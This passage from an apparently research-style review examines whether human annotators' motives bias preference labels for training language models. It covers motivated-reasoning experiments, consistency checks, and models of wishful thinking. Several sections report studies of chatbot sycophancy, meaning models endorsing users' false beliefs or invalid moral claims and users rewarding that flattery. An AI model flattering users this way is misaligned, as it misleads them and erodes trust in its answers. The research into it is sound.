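| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and in 84% of those without one, so the cities with a ban did better. Many people don't work out the percentages. They see that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in only 75, or that it rose in only 107 cities without one, and conclude that bans increase crime. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. They also swapped the column headings for half of the participants, which reversed the correct answer without changing the numbers. The skin-cream tables used the same numbers, also with the headings in both orders.

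Overall, 59% of participants got the task wrong. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on the skin-cream version, but on the gun-ban version people did better when the correct answer suited their politics. Both versions need the same arithmetic, so poor numeracy or a general habit of taking shortcuts can't explain the political gap.

The study is best known for its finding about numeracy, the ability and willingness to reason with numbers. Among people who answered seven of nine questions correctly on a numeracy test, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics fitted the wrong one. Among people who answered three correctly, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues inferred that skilled people do the full calculation only when their first impression is unwelcome. If that were true of annotators, hiring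 more capable ones could make motivated labeling worse. But the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points.

Later studies mostly support the political gap but not the role of numeracy. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning but did not find that it was stronger among more numerate people. In an email that Gelman (2018) published in *Dan Kahan tells this story*, Kahan objected that it was misleading to call this a failed replication, because the two studies differed in size and in how much their participants varied in numeracy and ideology.

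Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) designed the replication in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* to meet that objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after checking with one of the original researchers that it was suitable, and used five political topics. Participants were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped them equally whether or not the answer was welcome. On gun control alone, the political effect was about 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate people. This is the opposite of the original pattern, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

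Two other studies support this. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that numeracy did not significantly change how strongly people's attitudes biased their reading of evidence. McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, asked 2,799 people about gun control data and examined their reasons. People reached correct conclusions more often when those conclusions were welcome, because they had found some convenient argument for a conclusion that happened to be right. They had not found the valid statistical argument more often, which explains why numeracy need not matter. So a developer can't take a correct label, or even a plausible written justification, as proof that the annotator judged without a motive.

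### Prior beliefs and the neutral item

The skin-cream comparison can't rule out prior beliefs as the cause of the political gap, and neither can the outcome-switching experiments. Hardly anyone has an opinion about an invented cream, but many people already believe that gun bans work or that they don't. Stagnaro and colleagues measured participants' prior beliefs and adjusted for them, which reduced the political effect only from 9.3 points to 8.1. That suggests identity matters too, though if the measure of belief was imprecise, part of the remaining 8.1 points would still come from prior beliefs.

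How much either influence matters depends on how hard the item is. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) ran two British experiments with tables about whether permitting more Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism. They compared people who scored very high and very low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures attitudes to authority and tradition. In the second experiment, 64% of high scorers read the table correctly when it showed extremism rising, and 31% did when it showed extremism falling. When they saw the same table again with the percentages filled in, the figures were 64% and 62%. Some of the improvement may come from practice, since nobody saw the table twice without the percentages. Still, the result fits the formula for preference labels, in which a motive has little influence once one answer is clearly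 better. Giving annotators checked facts beside each answer might therefore reduce motivated labels without identifying who made them.

The first British experiment also shows that a control item can turn out not to be neutral. High scorers solved the skin-cream problem 68% of the time when the cream worked and 36% of the time when it made rashes worse. Low scorers showed no such difference. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that people find one answer more believable from the start because they expect a rash cream to help. That doesn't explain why the two groups differed, and the difference did not recur in their second experiment. A developer who had subtracted the gap on this one item would have badly misestimated the motive's effect.

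### Matching items on knowledge

The pharmacist item's main weakness as a control for teachers is that it matches the contested item in form but not in how much they know about the subject. Classroom experience can produce a gap on the AI tutor item and none on the pharmacist item, so expertise could explain the whole 0.65.

Expertise can also hide a motive. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, describes an experiment that varied the facts of legal problems to provoke politically biased readings of a statute. Members of the public and law students gave biased readings, but judges and lawyers did not. Kahan argues that professional training protects people from bias only within their own field. If so, teachers may judge arguments about classrooms more carefully than arguments about pharmacies. Their lean of 0.20 on the pharmacist item would then be larger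 than the baseline lean they bring to AI tutors, and subtracting it would understate the motive. The protection isn't reliable even within a field, since the forensic experts favoured whichever side they thought was paying them.

A closer match for the contested item would be "Can AI tutors replace textbooks?" It involves the same technology and classrooms, and teachers know a good deal about both, but few earn their living from textbooks. If teachers are as sceptical about replacing textbooks as about replacing teachers, the likelier explanation is knowledge or a general dislike of AI in schools. If they are sceptical only when the answer threatens their jobs, a motive becomes more plausible. Even then, the difference could come from experience, since a teacher may have learned that explaining a topic is easy to automate but keeping order is not.

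The developer can check the match before collecting the main data. Annotators with no stake in either item should split about the same way on both. The answers should differ by similar amounts in length, tone and use of evidence, and both conclusions should seem about equally plausible to someone who has not read the arguments. Asking a few teachers which answer they hope is true will show whether they have a stake in the supposedly neutral item, for instance because they see replacing textbooks as the first step towards replacing teachers. Using a dozen or more neutral items also reduces the effect of any one that gives results as odd as the skin cream item did.

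### A message that tells an unbiased person nothing

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) accounts for prior knowledge by fitting each item to what the participant already believes, so that even an expert has no honest reason to prefer one answer.

Participants first guessed a number. One question gave the rate of murders and manslaughters in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million Americans, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of his time in office. Participants gave their median guess, the number they thought the answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the answer was higher than their guess, or that it was lower. The message came from a randomly chosen source, either one that always told the truth or one that always lied, and participants didn't know which. Finally, they estimated the probability that the source was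 the honest one. Both the guess and the estimate could improve their chance of a $10 bonus, so they had a reason to take care with both.

Suppose a Republican guesses 60, and the message says that the true figure is higher. That is welcome news for someone who wants to believe that crime got worse under Obama. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the source is honest = odds before the message × P(answer above 60) / P(answer below 60)

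An honest source sends "higher" only if the answer is above 60, and a lying source sends it only if the answer is below 60. The participant has just said that these are equally likely, so the fraction is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true for "lower". An unbiased person should therefore trust both messages equally, however much they know about crime. Someone who reacts too weakly to evidence or clings to old beliefs should also trust them equally, because neither message gives any evidence about whether the source is honest, so trusting the welcome message more is a sign of motive.

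Thaler ran the experiment in 2018 with about 1,000 Americans. On political topics, participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be honest than messages that did not. The effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics, including climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination, and was larger among stronger partisans. Participants also estimated how their scores compared with those of 100 earlier participants. They were more willing to trust a message that they had scored higher than they estimated, so the motive need not be political.

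The neutral topics were the latitude and longitude of the centre of the United States and a randomly drawn number. Participants trusted welcome political messages 3.7 points more than neutral messages, and unwelcome ones 4.8 points less. They were therefore both too trusting of welcome messages and too suspicious of unwelcome ones, which a comparison without the neutral topics could not have shown.

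On political topics, but not on neutral ones, participants also trusted false messages about 6 points more than true ones. This happens because motives shape the first guess. Someone who wants the murder rate to be high has probably already guessed too high, so an honest source will tell them the answer is lower, and a lying source will tell them it is higher.

The inference fails if people misstate their median. A Republican who expects a rate of 70 but says 60, perhaps to seem fair-minded, has good reason to believe a message that the rate is above 60. Thaler found similar results among people whose guess lay exactly halfway between the upper and lower bounds they had given, which suggests that confusion about medians was not the cause. Participants also did no better or worse in the first round, before they knew they would have to judge a source, so strategic guessing seems unlikely. It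 is harder to rule out that the message made people think again and move towards what they had believed all along. The main evidence against this is indirect, namely that participants spent about as long on welcome messages as on unwelcome ones. A replication a year later gave the same main results.

A developer could use this design to test annotators before they label anything. For example, teachers might guess how many of the 100 pupils in a trial learned as much from an AI tutor as from a teacher. The developer would then tell them that the true number is higher or lower than their guess, and ask how much they trust the source of that message. A teacher who knows the research well will be more certain of her guess, but she should still think the true number is equally likely to be above or below it. Classroom experience therefore can't explain a difference in trust between the two messages,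 although it can on the pharmacist item.

The method needs a question with a numerical answer, so it can't test a judgment about which of two essays is better. It shows that a group has a motive on a subject, but the developer still has to find out whether that motive affects the group's preference labels. The effect in Thaler's experiment was also modest. Participants thought welcome messages had about a 62% chance of being honest, and unwelcome ones about 53%. Half of that gap in log-odds is about 0.18, well below the 0.65 left over in the teacher example. The two numbers are only loosely comparable, though, because trusting an anonymous source and preferring one essay to another are different judgments.

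### Annotators who contradict themselves

Neutral items let researchers compare annotators with one another, while consistency checks test whether the same person labels an item consistently when it is repeated or reworded. Ghafouri and colleagues used such checks to look for non-attitudes in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM participants scored chatbot answers, and 100 PluriHarms annotators rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100. Most preference datasets don't allow this analysis because annotators rarely see the same answer twice.

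In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person had rated the same exchange with the same model more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart. When a model answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", one annotator rated the reply three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, because the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. In another 14 cases, they thought the annotator had made up a judgment on the spot from whatever came to mind. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

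The 57% is a share of cases chosen for being inconsistent, so it does not mean that most labels in PRISM are non-attitudes. The classification also depended on the researchers' view of which exchanges deserve an opinion. The annotator may have scored the greeting against other answers she had recently seen, in which case she gave it a low score because those answers were better, not because she lacked a view.

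In PluriHarms no request appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared requests with nearly the same meaning. On three such pairs, 16.7% of the harm ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests.

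The labels that remain after such filtering aren't necessarily better. An annotator who scores every request 100 is perfectly consistent, so part of the link between consistency and high harm ratings may come from people who use only the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't use a questionnaire to predict who will be inconsistent.

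Contradictions are also harder to interpret when annotators choose between two answers instead of scoring them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who finds two answers equally good will pick each half the time, and so contradict herself on half of repeats, even if she has considered both carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference. A repeated item is most informative when one answer is plainly better, because a thoughtful annotator should then choose it both times.

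### Why a motivated annotator passes

A motive makes people more consistent. If the chance of choosing A is P each time, and the two choices are independent, the chance of giving the same label twice is

P² + (1 − P)²

On a pair of equally good answers, an annotator with no view chooses A half the time and repeats her label half the time. A teacher with a motive of strength 1 chooses A 73% of the time and repeats her label 61% of the time. With a motive of strength 3, she chooses A 95% of the time and repeats her label 91% of the time. Checking whether she repeats her label therefore will not catch her, and neither will rewording the answers, as long as she can still tell which one says that schools need teachers.

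Filtering by consistency can therefore increase the bias. Suppose that 20 of 100 annotators are teachers with a motive of strength 3 for A, and the other 80 have no view and choose at random. A gets about 59% of the labels, although the answers are equally good. If the developer keeps only those who gave the same label twice, about 18 teachers and 40 others remain, and A's share rises to 66%. The filter correctly removes half of the annotators who have no view, but this gives the teachers more weight.

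Ghafouri and colleagues recognise a similar limit in their checks, which cannot detect an annotator who interprets "helpful" unusually but consistently. They recommend differential item functioning, a method from psychological testing in which the researcher finds people in two groups who answer most items alike, then looks for items on which they differ. When used to study motives, this method is a neutral-item comparison with many controls. If teachers and non-teachers agree about pharmacists, textbooks and tax advice but disagree about AI tutors, that disagreement needs a further explanation.

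A developer could also run a consistency check that varies whether the annotator has a stake in the question. A teacher would compare two answers about whether AI can replace teachers, and some days later two answers with the same structure, evidence and length about whether it can replace pharmacists. If she rejects a small trial as worthless when it favours AI tutors but accepts an equally small one that favours automated pharmacies, she has applied two standards to the same kind of evidence. Comparing each annotator with herself largely cancels out lasting habits such as leniency or a taste for long answers. Half the annotators should see the pharmacist version first, in case people try to stick to the standard they used earlier. Teachers may still have sound reasons to think that a small trial is weaker evidence about classrooms than about pharmacies. The developer would therefore need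 to see the same double standard over many pairs, and not see it in annotators who have worked in schools but have no job there to lose.

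## Signs of motivated labels in existing preference datasets

Developers collected most existing preference data without any of these checks, but annotators' motives may still have left traces in the labels. Researchers have mostly looked for one such trace, a preference for answers that agree with the user. When annotators ask the questions themselves, or pretend to have asked them, the answer that agrees with the user is usually the one they would like to be true.

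### An early search for flattery

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model to predict the annotator's choice from these features. The model predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

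Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, although an authoritative tone predicted better in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers also had an advantage. Even the strongest features raised an answer's chance of winning only from 50% to about 56%, which is 0.24 in log-odds and a quarter of the strength of the teacher's imagined motive.

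The regression does not show whether the user was right. If a user believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, an answer that agrees is correct. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for truthfulness, but only as GPT-4 judged it, and many beliefs people bring to a chatbot are opinions that are neither true nor false.

A second experiment in the same paper shows that people can prefer false agreement even when they have no personal stake. Sharma and colleagues wrote messages in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, for example that the sun looks yellow from space. Crowdworkers chose between a reply that explained the error and a persuasive reply that endorsed it. They had not written the messages and could not look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Their wrong choices were probably honest mistakes. The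 endorsing replies were unusually convincing because a reward model had been used to select each one from 4,096 attempts.

A chatbot's flattery is weak evidence about the people who labelled its training data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Flattery in these models therefore came mainly from earlier stages of training.

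### Checking whether the user was right

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) added the distinction that the early regression lacked. The researchers, most of them at Meta, examined three datasets. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people ask their own questions and vote between two models' answers. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset. For Community Alignment, which was designed to study differences in values, annotators in five countries chose among four answers.

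A language model identified users' claims and classified each one, for instance as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It then rated every answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. In a test on 299 items, the model matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time on whether an answer agreed inappropriately. The analysis covered 41,783 conversations with at least one claim. For Community Alignment, the researchers split each choice among four answers into pairs.

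The main measure is the percentage of pairs in which annotators preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. A positive difference means annotators tended to choose the more agreeable answer.

| Gap in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
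| Valid claims about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In every dataset, the most common result was a tie, with both answers equally agreeable. Many of the larger gaps involve valid claims, where a good annotator should prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter because people generally like agreement.

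The main exception is invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, which are mistaken judgments about right and wrong or about other people. On these, voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Motivated voting would produce this pattern, since people want to hear that they behaved well and that someone else did not.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this figure. First, Bhattacharjee and colleagues report every category with more than 100 comparisons. The standard error for a category near that minimum would be about 7 points, and the largest of many noisy figures is likely to be an overestimate. Second, the average Arena conversation contains two or three claims, and the analysis appears to classify the whole conversation by its least valid claim, so in some of these cases the moral claim may have been reasonable and the error about something else.

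The choice of grader also affects the results. When the researchers repeated the analysis with two other language models, the gaps stayed positive in all three datasets, but the models often disagreed about which answer in a pair was more agreeable. The strictest grader marked 42% of answers as inappropriate agreement, and the most lenient marked 31%.

### Wrong agreement and wrong contradiction

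An annotator who cares only about quality should reject both an answer that endorses a false claim and one that disputes a true claim. Someone who wants the user to be right will forgive the first error more readily than the second. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report both errors but do not combine them in this way.

In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 8.8%. Only the preferred answer contradicted inappropriately in 2.2% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 6.3%. In these pairs, voters therefore slightly favoured the answer that agreed inappropriately, but rejected the one that contradicted inappropriately almost three times as often as they preferred it.

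The earlier formula can turn this into a rough estimate. Let q be the penalty that annotators give an answer for either error, and m their lean towards the user's side. Then

wrong agreement: m − q = ln(10.9 / 8.8) = 0.21

wrong contradiction: −m − q = ln(2.2 / 6.3) = −1.05

This gives m = 0.63 and q = 0.42. The same calculation gives a lean of 0.34 for HH-RLHF and 0.23 for Community Alignment.

The estimates assume that the two errors are equally serious and equally easy to notice, which is doubtful. Almost anyone can see that a chatbot is wrong to dispute a well-known fact, but in the misconception experiment, people without a stake sometimes failed to notice when a chatbot endorsed a falsehood. Honest ignorance would therefore also make m positive. A grader that is too quick to call agreement inappropriate would have the same effect, because annotators would be right to like many of the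 answers it marked as errors.

### Judging answers to one's own question

The lean is largest in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. Suppose a voter writes that her sister is selfish for refusing to lend her money. If the chatbot agrees, she can stay angry without feeling guilty. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe HH-RLHF's annotators as crowdworkers who played the role of users and chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. A worker judging the same message isn't involved in the dispute. The two datasets therefore offer a rough natural comparison of annotators with and without a personal stake.

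If the stake matters, unwarranted agreement should win more often in Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral claims it did, with a gap of 23.4 points compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and the estimated lean was nearly twice as large in Chatbot Arena. But most of the other results don't fit. The overall gap was slightly smaller in Chatbot Arena, though only because it has more ties. When one answer in a pair was more agreeable, annotators chose it 59% of the time in both datasets. With one of the other graders, the gap was larger in Chatbot Arena, at 10.2 points compared with 7.1 in HH-RLHF. Pride in their own work should also make voters favour answers that endorse it, but for unverifiable claims about the user's own actions or work, the gap was 7.9 points in Chatbot Arena and 8.6 in HH-RLHF.

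The datasets differ in too many other ways for the contrast to isolate the effect of having a stake. The two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may win because the model behind it writes better. HH-RLHF's workers had to pick the more helpful answer, while Arena voters could choose whichever they liked. Chatbot Arena also has more invalid claims and many more users who seem closed to criticism. Someone who makes a false claim usually believes it and so has an honest reason to prefer the answer that agrees, while a crowdworker playing that role may know the claim is false.

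An annotator playing the part of a user can also reproduce the preferences of someone with a stake in the answer. A conscientious worker might reason that the user wants sympathy and choose the sympathetic answer on her behalf. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the gap was 21.8 points when the user seemed closed to criticism and 13.4 when the user invited it. In HH-RLHF, the figures were 19.3 and 13.9. This is some evidence of the effect, because both groups favoured agreement more when the user seemed to want it, although only the Chatbot Arena voters were judging answers to their own messages.

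### When a wrong answer could do harm

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also classified claims by "stakes", meaning the harm a wrong reply could do to the user, such as a health risk or a large financial loss. They did not measure what the annotator stood to gain. The gap rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. It changed little in Community Alignment, from 1.0 to 1.8.

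One explanation is that people with a serious problem want reassurance, while a worker without that problem is free to choose the cautious answer. If so, the personal stake matters most where flattery is most dangerous. But a personal stake can also make people care more about accuracy, since someone asking about her own chest pain has more to lose from false comfort than a worker paid to imagine it. That would have explained an equally large shift in the other direction just as well.

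The serious conversations may also differ in content. If high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena are more often valid, good annotators would show a larger preference for agreement. HH-RLHF's workers may have preferred caution whenever the subject was dangerous. A useful next step would be to compare the two datasets on high-stakes claims that are equally valid and concern the same subjects, although few conversations might meet both conditions.

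### Flattering advice about a quarrel

In the third study of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot in eight rounds of live chat. The researchers randomly assigned them a model that sided with them or one that disapproved of what they had done. People whose model sided with them rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

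Two earlier studies, with 1,605 people in total, used imagined conflicts. Each participant imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, then read one reply. Participants rated the quality of flattering replies 0.64 points higher in one study and 0.90 points higher in the other. Across all three studies, the difference was between 9% and 15%.

These results show that people reward flattery about a personal conflict, but not that they do so because they lived through it, since the effect was no larger for real conflicts than for imagined ones. The comparison can't rule out an effect of real involvement either, because the estimates overlap and reading one fixed reply is very different from chatting for eight rounds. As with HH-RLHF's workers, imagining oneself as the user may be enough to make people reward flattery.

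The critical model may also have deserved its lower ratings. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the critical model in the third study was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", although the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. The study had no neutral model for comparison. Flattery also made participants surer that they had been in the right, by about one point out of seven, so many may have sincerely thought the flattering model's advice was correct by the time they rated it. Participants often described that model as objective or fair.

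Tone may explain some of people's preferences. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three existing datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's view of the situation. People who like kind wording are not necessarily motivated to reach a particular conclusion.

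A stronger test would ask both parties to a dispute to rate the same advice. If two flatmates disagree about the washing-up, advice that sides with one is welcome to her and unwelcome to the other, so their ratings would correspond to q + m and q − m. However, their ratings could also differ because they remember events differently. A researcher could remove this difference by using written disputes and randomly assigning each annotator a person to imagine being. One of the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used contains 1,591 suitable disputes, each told from both sides.

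### Tired or distressed annotators

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a rival explanation that doesn't require the annotator to have a stake. Sustained strain may change her mood, attention and self-control, and therefore the kind of answer she prefers. For example, a worker who has spent the morning labelling violent posts might spend the afternoon choosing whichever answer opens with sympathy. Her labels could look like a preference for flattery, even though she doesn't care whether the user is right.

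This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data from preference annotators to support it. They suggest that workers who also moderate content or label it for safety could carry psychological strain from that work into preference labelling, or that distressing conversations in the preference task could cause strain directly. Most public evidence of such strain comes from people who do moderation or safety labelling.

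Strain might contribute to the preference for agreement among HH-RLHF's paid workers. It is a less natural explanation for Chatbot Arena, which has the largest gap for invalid claims, because visitors there can leave whenever they like. The effect of a motive should also depend on the claim, so a teacher might favour agreement about AI tutors but not about pharmacists. Strain should affect her labels on both subjects and vary with her hours and recent tasks. A developer could check this by giving the same worker similar pairs at the start and end of a shift, or before and after a break.

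### What the datasets leave out

Public preference datasets seldom contain the information needed for such checks. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, these datasets normally include the prompt, the answers and the choice, and often the time. Annotator IDs are not reliably available, and records of workload, breaks and earlier tasks are usually missing.

Without annotator codes, an analyst can't tell whether a gap comes from many people with a slight lean or a few with a strong one. The analyst also can't tell whether people who prefer agreeable answers about their own quarrels also prefer them about tax or gardening, which would suggest a general taste for agreeable answers.

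Annotators sometimes contradict themselves, so giving them the same items more than once would show how much of the preference for agreement is stable. But a stable preference could still come from a motive, a belief or a value. To tell these apart, the data would have to record whether the annotator wrote the question, whether she believed the claim before reading the answers, and which answer she hoped was right.

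A developer could still obtain some of this information by taking the Chatbot Arena conversations with invalid moral claims and asking strangers to choose between the same two answers. Only the annotator would differ. If one answer is more agreeable in about half of the pairs, as in Chatbot Arena overall, 200 conversations would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between the original voters and the strangers. The labels would probably cost a few hundred dollars.

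The strangers should choose the answer they prefer themselves, without guessing what the user wanted. They would still know less than the original voter about her sister, and might be less inclined to believe that the sister is selfish, so the developer should ask them whether they agree with the user's claim before showing them the answers. The most informative comparison would be with strangers who agree with the voter but have no quarrel of their own.

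## What can be inferred about a motivated annotator in theory

A label depends on what the annotator believes and on what she wants. A Chatbot Arena voter who picks the answer that calls her sister selfish may think it is accurate, or may want an excuse to stay angry. If a developer knew what the voter wanted, the developer could infer her beliefs from her choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of tennis players, who want to win the point, so their serves reveal what they think will work. Inferring a motivated annotator's beliefs is harder, because what she wants changes what she believes.

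### How a wish changes a belief

Suppose that the two answers about AI tutors are equally well written, so a teacher will choose the one whose conclusion she thinks is more likely to be true. She would like it to be true that AI tutors cannot replace teachers. If she had no stake in the matter, she would give that a probability of 0.40 and choose answer B, which says they can.

Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, represents a motive by multiplying the honest probability of each possibility, or state, by a number that is larger for states with a higher payoff:

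held belief in a state = p·f(u) / (sum of p·f(u) over all states)

Here p is the honest probability of the state, u is the person's payoff in it, and f is any positive function that increases with the payoff. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. If f is twice as large in the welcome state, the teacher's belief in that state becomes

(0.40 × 2) / (0.40 × 2 + 0.60 × 1) = 0.80 / 1.40 = 0.57

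She now thinks A is more likely to be right, so her label flips, but she is still reporting what she believes. In log-odds, the motive has added ln 2, or 0.69, to an honest belief of −0.41. The motive therefore works like the m·s term in the earlier formula, except that it shifts her belief instead of directly shifting her choice.

*Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019) explains where f might come from. In its model, people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, but a belief becomes harder to hold the further it departs from what an objective observer would think. The best compromise between the two gives f = e^(θu), where θ measures how easily the person can distort her beliefs. Doubling the difference in payoff between the two states then squares the ratio of their f values, from 2 to 4, and raises the teacher's belief to 0.73.

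The motive hardly changes beliefs that are nearly certain. With a ratio of 2, an honest belief of 0.95 becomes 0.97, and a state that the annotator considers impossible stays at probability zero. At this ratio, the motive changes her label only if her honest belief is between one third and one half.

In a second version of the model, people distort each new piece of information instead of their overall conclusion. They then combine the distorted pieces correctly, so a developer who checked only that step would find nothing wrong. Two people who start with different opinions can read the same report and both become more confident in their own view.

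### The same belief from different evidence

A hypothetical colleague with no stake also starts at 0.40, but she has read a trial whose result was twice as likely if AI tutors cannot replace teachers as if they can. Bayes' rule doubles her odds, so her belief also becomes 0.57 and she also chooses A. Neither her label nor her stated belief distinguishes her from the motivated teacher. Qiao notes that the formula gives the same result if f multiplies the person's starting belief, so the motivated teacher also looks like someone who started out more sceptical.

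New evidence doesn't distinguish the two women either. If both read a study whose result is three times as likely if AI tutors can replace teachers, both their probabilities fall from 0.57 to 0.31. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* generalizes this result. In a natural model of motivated belief, every motivated person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unmotivated person who would hold identical beliefs after seeing any evidence. Comparing how Democrats and Republicans respond to information therefore can't reveal a motive, even if researchers follow them over time or ask about several subjects.

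Some of the earlier experiments can still provide evidence of motives despite this equivalence. A motive that shifts a belief once, by a fixed amount, is indistinguishable from a different starting point. But Little and Nunnari looked for a motive that switches on partway through, and the median guesses in Thaler's experiment would already include any fixed shift. The extra trust in welcome messages therefore suggests that motives also affected how participants judged each new message.

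### The same choices from a taste for risk

A developer who sees only choices, not stated beliefs, faces a further ambiguity. Suppose the teacher can choose between a ticket that pays $10 if a panel accepts answer A and a certain $4.50. The honest chance that the panel will accept A is 0.40, so the ticket is worth $4 on average, and an unbiased person who cares only about the average takes the $4.50. If holding the ticket doubles f in the state where it pays, the teacher thinks the chance is 0.57 and expects $5.71 from the ticket. After subtracting the cost of distorting her belief, as Caplin and Leahy define it, the ticket is worth $4.85 to her, so she takes it.

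Her colleague believes that the chance is 0.40 but likes to gamble. She values x dollars at 2^(x/10), which means that each extra dollar is worth a little more to her than the last. For her,

ticket: 0.40 × 2 + 0.60 × 1 = 1.40

certain $4.50: 2^0.45 = 1.37

She also takes the ticket. Both women would give it up for any guaranteed sum above $4.85, so the developer can't learn which of them is the wishful thinker by varying the offer.

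Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, prove the general result. A person who forms beliefs in this way behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose payoff is e^(ρu) instead of u, where ρ is the strength of the wishful thinking. This function curves upwards in u, which makes that person less averse to risk. Burgh and Melo (2025), in *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking*, make a quite different assumption, that people can freely inflate the probability of a good outcome, but only up to a fixed multiple. Their wishful thinkers also behave as risk seekers.

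The confusion matters if an AI system is used to learn what people want. One example in Augias and Barreto is a preventive treatment that costs money or is inconvenient. Skipping it leads to the best outcome if the risk of infection is low, so wishful patients skip it more often than unbiased ones. A system that treated their beliefs as unbiased would infer that they don't mind risking their health, and might advise them accordingly.

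Caplin and Leahy suggest combining data on choices with data on beliefs. If asked for the chance that the panel will accept A, the teacher would say 0.57 and the gambler 0.40. These answers distinguish wishful thinking from a taste for risk, but they don't distinguish the teacher from the colleague who had read a different trial.

Paying for an accurate forecast can distort the answer. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, points out that choices don't reveal beliefs unless the researcher assumes that a person's preferences are the same in every state. Suppose the teacher would value a dollar one and a half times as much if AI tutors took over, because she would be out of work. A paid forecast then serves partly as insurance, so she gains by overstating the probability of the outcome she fears. She would report her belief of 0.57 in the welcome state as 0.47, which hides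 more than half of the motive's effect.

A report can also suggest self-deception where there is none. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes a wife who is more hopeful than an expert about her paralysed husband's recovery. She may be deceiving herself. But if money would mean more to her in a life where he recovers, she could give the same forecast while privately agreeing with the expert. The paper shows that one further observation can reveal whether a report differs from the person's belief, and in which direction. A sincere wishful thinker would pass this test, because her report matches what she believes.

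### Behaviour alone cannot show what someone wants

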